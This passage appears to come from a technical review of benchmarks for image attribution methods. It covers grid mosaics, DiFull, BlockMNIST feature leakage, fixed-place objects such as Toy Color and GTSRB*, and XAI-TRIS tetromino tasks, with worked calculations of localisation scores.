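*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses 2 by 2 grids of images, called mosaics. Two of the images belong to the class being explained and two to other classes, in random order. The Focus score is the share of positive importance that falls in the two matching cells, so its chance level is 1/2. Each image keeps the 224 by 224 pixel size used in training, so the mosaic is 448 by 448.

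They arranged the images in random order after testing all six possible arrangements with 2,812 mosaics each. Grad-CAM scored higher when the two matching images were next to each other, especially in the top row. This is probably partly because importance spills over the border between cells, which doesn't lower the score if the neighbouring cell also matches.

They also checked whether a map could score well by marking whatever stands out. Grad-CAM had an average Focus of 0.94 on a network trained to tell dogs from cats, and 0.49 on the same network with random weights. Randomising only the last layer lowered the score to about 0.5. A method that only traced outlines would fail this test, because the other two cells contain outlines too.

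The main comparison covered six attribution methods, three networks and four datasets. The next table gives the average Focus for three of the twelve combinations of network and dataset:

| Method | ResNet-18, dogs and cats (99% accuracy) | ResNet-18, ImageNet (61%) | AlexNet, ImageNet (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.97 | not tested | not tested |
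| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Grad-CAM had the highest average in eight of the twelve combinations, but it did poorly on CLEVR-XAI, where it put only 9% of its importance on the right object. The size of the target explains some of the difference. On a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM starts from a 14 by 14 grid of values for a whole mosaic, so 49 values cover each photograph. Many of the objects in CLEVR-XAI were smaller than the area covered by a single value.

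Scores were generally lower for less accurate networks. This could mean that the methods explain weak networks less well, or that weak networks find evidence for a class in the wrong images. Arias-Duart and colleagues use the second possibility to look for biases. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" scored 0.49 because it also marked a round patch on the iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. In another mosaic, where the patch was hardly visible, the score was 0.82. If the network does respond to the patch, the first map is correct despite its lower score.

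### Separating the cells inside the network

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) give a similar example in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, with two breeds of dog in one grid. Occlusion marked both dogs when it explained the class of only one of them. Because the network pools evidence from the whole grid, nobody could tell whether the second dog had raised the score.

Their solution, DiFull, changes the connections in the network but not its learned weights. Each of the four images passes through the convolutional layers separately and then has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns detected patterns into class scores. If x₁ is the image in the matching cell, g the convolutional layers and h the head, the score for its class c is

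F_c = h_c(g(x₁))

The other images, x₂, x₃ and x₄, do not appear in the formula, so changing them cannot change the score. Any importance that a saliency map assigns to their cells is therefore wrong. Blacking out the other cells would not give the same guarantee, because a black patch is still an input, and the network may respond to its shape or position.

Rao and colleagues put a second image of the same class in the opposite corner, where it cannot affect the score. A method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both images. The researchers produced 2,000 maps per method, using only images that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

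The methods ranked very differently in DiFull than in the ordinary grid pointing game. In the ordinary game, Grad-CAM localised well, while the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at the pixel level. In DiFull, those three were nearly perfect and Grad-CAM did worse, because it marked both images of the class. Occlusion also did well in DiFull, but RISE did poorly in both tests. RISE uses random masks, so a pixel in the wrong cell gets credit whenever it is visible together with the right pixels.

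A small example shows why Grad-CAM fails. Suppose a feature map has one value for each of four cells, 3 in the two cells with a cat and 0 in the others. Only the first cat affects the model's output, so the gradient is 1 in its cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the map, which gives a weight of 1/4, and multiplies every cell by it. Both cats get 0.75, so the localisation score is 0.5. Multiplying each value by its own gradient instead gives 3 for the first cat and 0 for the second, so the localisation score is 1.

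The near-perfect results of the gradient methods were almost guaranteed, because the gradient of a class score is zero at any pixel the score does not depend on. DiFull can prove that a map is wrong if it marks cells that cannot affect the class score, but a high result shows only that the map avoids those cells. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot test whether a map puts importance in the right place within the matching cell.

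DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull that keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid. Units near a border can then respond to the neighbouring image. The results were very similar to DiFull's.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods usually explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier. When they applied every method to the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game. Grad-CAM localised very poorly when they applied it to early layers.

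Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient agree at the last layer of a ResNet because only an average over positions and a weighted sum come after it. The gradient for each feature map is therefore the same at every position, and averaging it, as Grad-CAM does, changes nothing. If A_k is feature map k and w_k is its weight for the class, both methods give maps proportional to Σ w_k A_k, except for negative values, which the localisation score ignores. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in this case comes from the choice of layer.

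Blurring also improved the pixel-level maps. Suppose half the pixels in the matching cell have the value +1.2 and half −1.0, while the other three cells have equal numbers of +1.0 and −1.0. The score counts only positive values, so it is 1.2 / (1.2 + 3 × 1.0) = 0.29, barely above chance. If blurring first averages neighbouring pixels, the matching cell has the value 0.1 and the others 0, so the score is 1. A map that scores near chance may therefore still contain information about the class.

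On a VGG11 network, blurred Integrated Gradients maps of the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM maps of the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. But the blur covered a square 257 pixels wide, wider than a cell, so the improved map shows little about which part of the photograph matters. Blurring did not help Input × Gradient on networks with batch normalisation, a step that centres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the centring scrambles the signs of the contributions.

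*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and added relevance propagation. Relevance propagation localised well at every layer, including the pixels, but the result depended heavily on a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. The localisation score counts only positive importance, so it may favour such a setting. The trends for the other methods held across the networks.

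### Negative importance and a test of the scores

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extend Focus to negative importance. They treat positive importance in the matching cells as true positives (TP) and elsewhere as false positives (FP). Negative importance counts as true negatives (TN) outside the matching cells and false negatives (FN) inside them. This gives the standard measures for classifiers, including:

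- precision = TP / (TP + FP), which is the same as Focus
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

If a map has 6 units of positive and 1 unit of negative importance in the matching cells, and 2 positive and 3 negative units elsewhere, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.86, its specificity 0.60 and its accuracy 0.75. Recall here has the unusual meaning of the share of importance in the matching cells that is positive. It does not measure how much of those cells the map covers.

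Fresz and colleagues compared eight methods on a VGG11 and a ResNet50, and none did well on every measure. The built-in maps of B-cos networks, which are similar to CoDA-Nets, had high precision but a specificity close to 0, because the maps contain hardly any negative values. On ImageNet mosaics, they recommend relevance propagation and SHAP, but even the highest average specificity on the ResNet50 was below 0.6.

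They then tested the measures themselves, using a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Psychologists check whether different raters rank people in the same order. Fresz and colleagues treat each mosaic as a rater that ranks the attribution methods. They measure the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every mosaic gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. For precision on the ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 with mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 with ImageNet mosaics. On the VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6. Mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog gave a lower alpha and much lower precision.

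The measures that use negative importance generally had a higher alpha than precision, which Fresz and colleagues treat as an advantage. But rankings can be consistent regardless of what the network computes. If a method almost never produces negative values, specificity will rank it last on nearly every mosaic. Fresz and colleagues note that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

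A second check tested whether the same mosaics were difficult for different methods. Most correlations between methods were below 0.8, but some were close to 1 on the mountain dogs. This suggests that these methods fail on the same mosaics when the network cannot separate the classes well.

### BlockMNIST and leaking gradients

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a grid benchmark that involves training. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the null block contains the same square pattern in every image. Either block can be on top.

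The networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, which is good evidence that the networks did not need it. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks, in both a ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block.

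Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They attribute it to gradient maps marking where a digit could be in other images, as well as where it is in this one. As evidence, they found that the leak disappeared from the gradient maps when the digit was always on top.

A simplified version of the data makes the mechanism easier to see. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are 0. A network can classify every input correctly by adding up the first five numbers. For the input

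(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

the gradient of that sum is

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Only the third number carries the signal, but the gradient is the same for all five positions where a signal can occur. Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on these data and found the same equal weighting.

Shah and colleagues also proved a more general result for inputs made of d blocks, with a signal in one of the first d/2 blocks and weak noise in all of them. The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Under certain conditions, training leads such a network to a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the inputs as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. They show that one such classifier has a gradient with the same non-zero size in each of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The theorem doesn't show that training always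 arrives at this particular classifier, and it doesn't cover deep networks like the ResNet-18.

As with network C in the green-square example, whether the leak is an error depends on what the map should show. Raising the first of the ten numbers would raise the sum. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight. They object that users read a saliency map as showing what mattered in that particular image, and would wrongly conclude that the null block mattered. Input × Gradient avoids the problem in the ten-number example because the empty places have the value 0. It might not in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains white lines.

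In networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, by contrast, the gradient maps highlighted the digit and left the null block almost blank. The same attribution method can therefore pass or fail on the same images depending on how the network was trained.

### Whether a grid is a fair test

One objection is that a grid of four photographs looks nothing like the single photographs in the training data. Arias-Duart and colleagues reply that each photograph is unaltered, so only the borders are unfamiliar to the network. This is reasonable for the early layers of a convolutional network, whose units respond to small areas. But units in deep layers can respond to parts of several photographs at once, and the final score combines scenes that the network never had to process together. The benchmarks also check the network's confidence only on the separate photographs, not on the grid.

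A more serious problem is that other cells may contain real evidence for the class. Using only confidently classified images does not rule this out, because confidence depends on the gap between class scores. Suppose a photograph of one breed of dog gives that breed a raw score of 15 and a similar breed a score of 10. If no other class comes close, the network's confidence in the first breed is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) = 99.3%, so the photograph passes a 99% filter even though it contains a lot of evidence for the second breed. If the grid also includes a dog of the second breed with a raw score of 15, and the other cells contribute nothing, a faithful map for the second breed would score only 15 / (15 + 10) = 0.60.

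DiFull removes this problem, but it tests a modified network. Without DiFull, a moderately low score on similar classes is weak evidence against a map. Large failures on very different classes, such as cats and sports cars, are stronger evidence.

A cell is also a less precise reference than an object, because the evidence for a class can be anywhere in a photograph of that class. A map that marked only the sky behind a bird would get a perfect score. This is an advantage in one respect, because the network may really use the sky, as the husky classifier used the snow. But the benchmark only tests whether a map separates classes and does not test whether it finds the right part of a photograph.

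The main argument for grids is practical. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note in their 2026 review that mosaics work with any dataset and do not require retraining. They need only class labels, not hand-drawn masks. Developers can test attribution methods on the network people will use, so they don't have to assume that results from a network trained on artificial shapes carry over to it.

### Grid tests on transformers

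Researchers still use the grid pointing game to test new methods, and have extended it to vision transformers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measures how well maps localise the right cell after adding random noise to the image. On a ResNet-18, relevance propagation did best at pixel level. At the last layer, Grad-CAM scored highest with and without noise, except on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Gradient methods and class activation maps scored higher at pixel level after randomized smoothing, possibly because it removed unstable importance values from the wrong cells.

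The exception for the transformer is unsurprising, because a transformer can combine information from every part of the image from its first layer. By the last layer, the values at a position in one cell may depend on all the other cells. This also makes it harder to argue that the model processes each photograph in a grid as it would process it alone.

*DAVE* (2026) introduces an attribution method for transformers and uses the grid test to compare it with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and methods designed for transformers. The paper describes the test as checking whether the most important location falls in the right region, whereas Böhle and colleagues measured the share of positive importance inside that region. Grid-test results are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

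## An object in one fixed place, and what changes when it moves

Grid images have fixed cells, but the class in each cell varies from image to image. Some tests instead keep the element in the same place in every image. Such images are easy to build and need only one mask, but a map can mark the right place without depending on the network.

### Two rules in a 5 by 5 image

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduces a dataset called Toy Color, made of images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image from the corners alone or from the top row alone. The other 18 pixels are useless, so a faithful map of an accurate network should leave them blank.

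Ross and colleagues trained a small fully connected network and explained it with the plain gradient and with LIME. Both methods marked the corners. The network learned the corner rule every time they trained it from new random weights.

This correct result would get mediocre scores on some metrics if the mask covered all seven useful pixels. A map spread evenly over the four corners would have a mass accuracy of 1.00 but an IoU of only 4/7, or 0.57.

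Ross and colleagues then made the network use the other rule by adding a penalty to its training:

λ × Σ (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)², summed over the colour values x_d of the corner pixels

Here ŷ_k is the network's probability for class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when changing a corner pixel would change the probabilities, so it discourages the network from relying on the corners. About 1,000 penalised images, or 5% of the dataset, were enough to switch the rule. If every training batch included some penalised images, 50 were enough. At intermediate strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules.

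Ross and colleagues also blocked both rules at once. Accuracy fell to chance and the gradient maps turned to noise, which suggests that the images contain no third clue. They warn that blocking both rules required such a strong penalty that the accuracy figure may be misleading.

Switching the rule changes the correct map without changing the images. A method that always marked the corners would be right for the first network and wrong for the second, so comparing the two networks exposes it. This check is partly circular for the gradient, because the penalty acts on the gradient itself. Applying the check to LIME would be a more independent test.

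In Decoy MNIST, their second image dataset, each handwritten digit has a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in one of the image's four corners, chosen at random. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on ordinary test digits, so it had clearly relied on the square. Both LIME and the gradient showed this reliance.

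In their 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give the digit as the correct region for Decoy MNIST. That is right for a network that ignores the square, but a map that marked only the digit would hide why the network trained without a penalty makes mistakes.

### A green rectangle on traffic signs

Szczepankiewicz and colleagues tested an object in a fixed place on photographs of traffic signs. In their dataset, GTSRB*, half of the images have a green rectangle in the bottom right corner, and the network has to determine whether the rectangle is there. They trained ResNet50, VGG16 and a smaller convolutional network called SCNN without the usual random flips and rotations, which would have moved the rectangle. All three networks classified more than 99% of the training and test images correctly.

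The experiment compared 13 attribution methods by rank accuracy on the images with a rectangle. Eigen-CAM, Eigen Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Poly-CAM have the same published scores as four other methods, to four decimal places on all three networks. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the next table leaves them out.

| Method | SCNN | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
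| Gradient | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fast-CAM | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Fast-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

On the two larger networks, seven of the nine methods scored between 0.81 and 0.90. The other two, Fast-CAM and Fast-CAM++, which build on Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, were clearly worse because they highlighted a blurred area around the rectangle.

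Most methods scored lower on SCNN. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had more capacity to overfit and so concentrated more on the corner. SCNN might also have used only part of the rectangle, or compared it with the pixels around it. Either would lower the rank accuracy of a faithful map. The error rates of all three networks are too low to show which explanation is right.

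### Moving and enlarging the rectangle

Szczepankiewicz and colleagues then changed the test images without retraining SCNN. They moved, enlarged or removed the rectangle, or added noise, and compared the maps mainly by eye. When they enlarged the rectangle, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation kept marking the small area the rectangle had covered in training. For the other five methods in the table, the marked area expanded towards the new outline. The methods split in much the same way when the rectangle moved. When the rectangle was removed, the same four methods still marked the corner, while the others showed no consistent pattern.

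Szczepankiewicz and colleagues conclude that the first four methods are more reliable and that the content of the image biases the others. This would be correct if SCNN had learned to look only at the corner, but the training images do not settle that. Two very different networks could classify them equally well:

- One network averages the amount of green in the bottom right corner and ignores the rest of the image.
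- The other slides a green template across the whole image and takes the highest response, like network A in the green-square example.

If the rectangle moves to the top left, the first network outputs "absent" and its gradient stays in the bottom right corner, while the second network outputs "present" and its gradient moves with the rectangle. Both maps are faithful, although they mark opposite corners.

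Szczepankiewicz and colleagues give only a few scores for the altered images, and they use the original corner as the mask, which assumes that SCNN behaves like the first network. SCNN's outputs on images with a moved rectangle would test this assumption more directly than the maps can. If SCNN behaves like the first network, Grad-CAM made the same error as in the DiFull grid test, where it marked a second object that could not affect the network's score.

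Szczepankiewicz and colleagues also argue that their results count against Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some gradient methods resemble edge detectors, because Guided Backpropagation did not outline the traffic signs. But they used only one network and one very distinctive rectangle, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. They acknowledge that the rectangle's sharp edge and unusual colour may have helped methods that respond strongly to image content.

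### From the rectangle to ordinary photographs

The same researchers ran three further tests in which the object's position varies more. Zings has 481 drawings of cartoon characters. Villains have yellow eyes and heroes have white eyes, and the mask covers the eyes. LISA* contains cropped photographs of traffic lights, and the network has to distinguish red from green. ImageNet-S50 has 752 ordinary photographs of 50 kinds of object, with outlines drawn by people. The next table gives the rank accuracy on ResNet50, which they used in all four tests.

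| Method | GTSRB* | Zings | LISA* | ImageNet-S50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Fast-CAM | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The methods differed much more on Zings and LISA* than on GTSRB*. Four methods led on Zings, and three of them also led on GTSRB*, but on ImageNet-S50 Grad-CAM and Fast-CAM ranked above all four.

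Several things besides the object's position changed between Zings and ImageNet-S50, so the results don't establish that methods which do well at a fixed place do badly when the object moves. ResNet50's accuracy was 93.75% on Zings and 76% on ImageNet-S50, so its decisions on ImageNet-S50 gave weaker evidence that it used the marked region. Objects in ordinary photographs are often large, which suits coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's and raises the chance level. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues add that the backgrounds may help the network, and that it might recognise a frog by its legs alone. For these reasons, they treat the ImageNet-S50 results as very uncertain.

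On an ordinary upright traffic light, the red lamp is at the top and the green one at the bottom, so a network can classify a LISA* image by the position of the bright spot and ignore its colour. It could even check only whether the top lamp is dark. A faithful map would then mark the top of a green light, which is outside the mask. The networks were at least 99.96% accurate, but that doesn't rule out this shortcut, because a network that used it could be just as accurate.

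### A map that ignores the network

If the element is always in the same place, a method that ignores both the image and the network can get a perfect score. Suppose each image is 10 by 10 pixels, the element is a 2 by 2 square that is always in the bottom right corner, and the method always gives 0.25 to each of the four pixels in that corner. Its map has a mass accuracy of 1.00 and a perfect result on every other score in the earlier comparison of maps A and B, including IoU and the earth mover's distance, even for a network with random weights.

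Now suppose that the square can be anywhere. It has 9 possible positions across and 9 down, or 81 in total:

- In 1 position, it covers all four marked pixels, and the map scores 1.00.
- In 2 positions, it covers two of them, and the map scores 0.50.
- In 1 position, it covers one of them, and the map scores 0.25.
- In the other 77 positions, the map scores 0.

The average is (1.00 + 2 × 0.50 + 0.25) / 81 = 0.028. This is lower than the 0.04 of a uniform map because the square seldom reaches the corner. A constant map that marks pixels away from the edges averages slightly more than the uniform map, at 4/81 = 0.049, because the square covers each of those pixels in 4 of the 81 positions.

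On GTSRB*, the constant map would therefore beat every real method in the table. Those methods do compute their results from the network, but a score of 0.87 at a fixed place doesn't show how much of the result depends on the network and how much on a general tendency to mark that part of an image.

Researchers can keep the object in one place for each network and still catch a constant map, provided the place differs between networks. They could train four networks on the same photographs, with the rectangle in a different corner for each network. The constant map would score 1.00 on one network and 0 on the other three, averaging 0.25. A method that responds to the network could score well on all four. Toy Color applies the same principle when it uses the penalty to switch the network from one rule to the other.

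### The same shapes in set places and in random ones

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, come closer to isolating the effect of position. Their images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. The main version has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels for each combination of task and background. There are four tasks:

- **LIN:** a T near the top left corner in one class, or an L near the bottom right corner in the other.
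- **MULT:** the same shapes in the same places, but each shape weakens the background noise beneath it instead of adding brightness.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, in the same places, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether both changes are in the same direction.
- **RIGID:** a T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

The background is independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, or a grey photograph from ImageNet. In all tasks except MULT, an image is a weighted sum:

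image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

A higher α makes the shape stand out more. Clark and colleagues chose α separately for each task and background so that the networks would reach at least 80% accuracy. They used a linear model, a four-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network. The linear model can solve only the LIN task. The next table gives average test accuracies in percent and lists the three values of α in the order of the backgrounds.

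| Task (α) | Network | Independent noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN (0.03, 0.02, 0.1) | Linear | 89.7 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| | Fully connected | 87.9 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| | Convolutional | 90.1 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| MULT (0.64, 0.04, 0.3) | Fully connected | 85.8 | 89.2 | 91.2 |
| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 91.3 |
| XOR (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | Fully connected | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
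| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RIGID (0.575, 0.375, 0.6) | Fully connected | 88.9 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

They tested 16 attribution methods on images that every suitable network had classified correctly. Their main scores were mass accuracy and a version of the earth mover's distance in which 1 is a perfect score. For comparison, they added four maps that do not use the network, including random values and outlines from edge-detection filters.

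The effect of moving the shapes depended heavily on the network. The fully connected network tended to have better maps when the shapes stayed in place, in MULT and XOR, while the convolutional network tended to have better maps when they moved. With smoothed noise in RIGID, both networks were at least 99.5% accurate, yet the quality of their maps differed greatly.

The structure of the networks makes this plausible. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so what it learns about a T in one place applies everywhere else. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel. If the shape can move by one pixel at a time, each shape has about 12,000 combinations of place and rotation, but each class has only 18,000 training images. The fully connected network is therefore trained on each combination only once or twice on average, and may combine many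 scattered pixels to reach its answer.

No method was best throughout, although most scored higher on MULT than on RIGID. The scores of PatternNet and PatternAttribution changed the most with position. Both use the training images to estimate which patterns carry the signal at each unit of the network. They did very well on LIN and were the best on XOR, but did worse on RIGID. Clark and colleagues observe that they seem to learn the complete pattern of both shapes. Every XOR image contains that complete pattern in the same place, so a nearly constant map is correct, and a good score does not show that the method can find a shape in a particular image.

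The background also affected scores, which were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. The drop in mass accuracy was largest on RIGID. On RIGID with smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter outperformed nearly all 16 methods.

### What else changes when the shapes move

Comparing RIGID with the other tasks still doesn't isolate the effect of position, because Clark and colleagues had to change several other things too.

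The moving shapes are much more visible. With independent noise, α is 0.575 on RIGID but 0.1 on XOR and 0.03 on LIN. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the RIGID results because objects in real images rarely stand out so clearly.

The moving shapes are also smaller. Each block is 4 by 4 pixels instead of 8 by 8, so a shape covers 64 pixels instead of 256. The mask shrinks even more. In the other three tasks, it covers both places in every image because, on LIN for example, the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L, as with the balls and thorns in an8Flower. On RIGID, the mask covers only the one shape present. Apart from a slight blurring of the edges, it shrinks from 512 pixels to 64, or from 12.5% of the image to 1.6%. This alone would reduce the mass accuracy of a uniform map by a factor of eight.

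Finally, the networks have to tell a T from an L by shape on RIGID, but not on LIN, where the brightness at either place is enough to identify the class. Both shapes have three blocks in a row and differ only in whether the fourth is beside the middle block or an end block. A network could rely mostly on that difference, and a faithful map would then cover only part of the mask.

An earlier version with images of 8 by 8 pixels is a fairer comparison. Its blocks are one pixel wide in every task, so the mask shrinks only by half, from 8 pixels to 4. The shapes still need a higher α when they move. On RIGID, most methods again produced better maps for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, although with smoothed noise the convolutional network was less accurate (88.8% against 99.9%). This supports the idea that the network's structure affects the maps of moving objects,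 and shows that the more accurate network does not always have the higher-scoring maps.

The clearest evidence about position comes from BlockMNIST, a dataset of stacked digit images by Shah and colleagues. When the digit was always on top, the gradient maps stopped highlighting the block without a digit, even though the images contained the same elements as before. Moving an object can therefore change even a perfectly faithful map.

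### Noise that neighbouring pixels share

Smoothing the noise lowers the scores because it turns background pixels into suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example with two values:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is noise that both values share. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (1, −1), so its mass accuracy is 0.5 if the mask covers only x₁.

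XAI-TRIS counts the importance on x₂ as an error, because Clark and colleagues regard a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. But the gradient accurately reflects the model, as it did with network C, so low scores with smoothed noise may come from faithful maps.

Gjølbye and colleagues designed a method, PatternLocal, that leaves suppressors out. It starts with a local linear approximation of the network, such as LIME's, and measures how each input varies with the approximation's output ỹ across similar training images:

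importance of x_j = Cov(x_j, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ stabilises the estimate. In the example, ỹ equals s, the covariance of x₁ with s is the variance of s, and the covariance of x₂ with s is 0. All the importance therefore falls on x₁, which gives a mass accuracy of 1.00. This map correctly shows where the signal is, but it leaves out the model's use of x₂.

On a fully connected network, PatternLocal did best overall on XOR and RIGID. On RIGID with smoothed noise, it still beat the other attribution methods, but edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the sharp lines of the shapes. The filters failed on their example brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. They also note that PatternLocal assumes some alignment between images. It compares the same input across many images, so it suits medical scans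 with a standard view better than ordinary photographs, where objects can be anywhere. Its good results on RIGID show that alignment is not strictly necessary, perhaps because PatternLocal gives more weight to training images that resemble the one it explains.

Another approach is to remove the shared noise before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five transformations to the 8 by 8 images with smoothed noise. Whitening replaces the pixel values with new values that are uncorrelated with one another. Three transformations brought the average scores, taken over 16 methods and all tasks, nearly back to their level with independent noise, but the benefit varied between methods and networks. Partial regression, which subtracts from each pixel whatever the other pixels can predict, was one of the two least effective.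 Yet in a calculation with two features, it was the only transformation that stopped the best possible linear classifier from using the suppressor.

The researchers trained a new network for each transformation, so the higher scores may mean that these networks relied less on the background. The scores do not show that the attribution methods became more accurate.

### Different placements test different abilities

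A network trained with one fixed place only has to read a known location. With random positions, it has to find an object anywhere, and with grid images it has to separate classes across cells. The placement also determines how well a map can score without using the network:

| Placement | What the network has to do | Average mass accuracy of a constant map |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | Read a known location | 1.00 |
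| Random position | Find the element anywhere | 0.03 to 0.05 for the 2 by 2 square |
| 2 by 2 grid with shuffled classes | Separate one class from the others | 0.25 |

Testing with an object in a fixed place is realistic for some purposes, such as checking whether a classifier relies on a date stamp that is always in the same corner of a photograph. In such cases, a failure like Fast-CAM's on VGG16 is useful evidence against a method, but a high score means little unless the map also changes when the network changes.

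### Why position cannot explain the differences between benchmarks

Comparing published benchmarks does not isolate the effect of position either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured how often the design choices in their 16 benchmarks occur together. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 if two choices are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly associated:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of benchmarks, χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the choices were unrelated, and m is the number of categories minus one, for whichever choice has fewer categories. For position and type of element, the review's table gives these counts:

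| Type of element | Predefined position | Random position |
|---|---|---|
| Simple figures | 1 | 5 |
| Complex figures | 0 | 5 |
| Real images | 5 | 0 |

Position has only two categories, so m is 1. The counts give χ² = 12.4, so V is √(12.4/16) = 0.88. Toy Color is the only benchmark with simple figures in predefined positions, and without it the association would be perfect. Comparing predefined with random positions in this collection therefore mostly means comparing photographs with drawn or rendered objects.

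V is 1.0 for position and background. According to the review, none of the six benchmarks with predefined positions has a background, and all ten with random positions do. This is partly a matter of definition, because whole photographs fill a grid image. Toy Color's classification is also debatable, since 18 of its 25 pixels are irrelevant to the label and could count as background. If Toy Color moved to the group with composed backgrounds, V would fall to 0.89.

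The association is not inevitable. Neither GTSRB* nor XAI-TRIS is among the 16 benchmarks, and both combine set places with a separate background.

The review also found that the best attribution method differs between benchmarks, although the benchmarks were meant to resolve conflicts between methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the context, including the network and the dataset. The review's data cannot show whether the type of element, the background or the position is responsible for the different results, because all three change together and the benchmarks also use different networks, scores and settings.

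Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see more agreement about which methods perform worst, because some never come first in any benchmark. They suggest these methods may be unreliable. This is weak evidence, because 16 benchmarks that each name one winner can have at most 16 different winners. At least half of the 32 methods in the review would therefore never come first, even if all were equally good. Several of the methods also appear in only one benchmark.

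## Images in which the object is missing

In a presence task, about half of the images usually lack the object. The network should answer "absent" for these images, and an attribution method can compute a map for that answer as for any other. However, the mask is empty, so there is no region to compare the map with.

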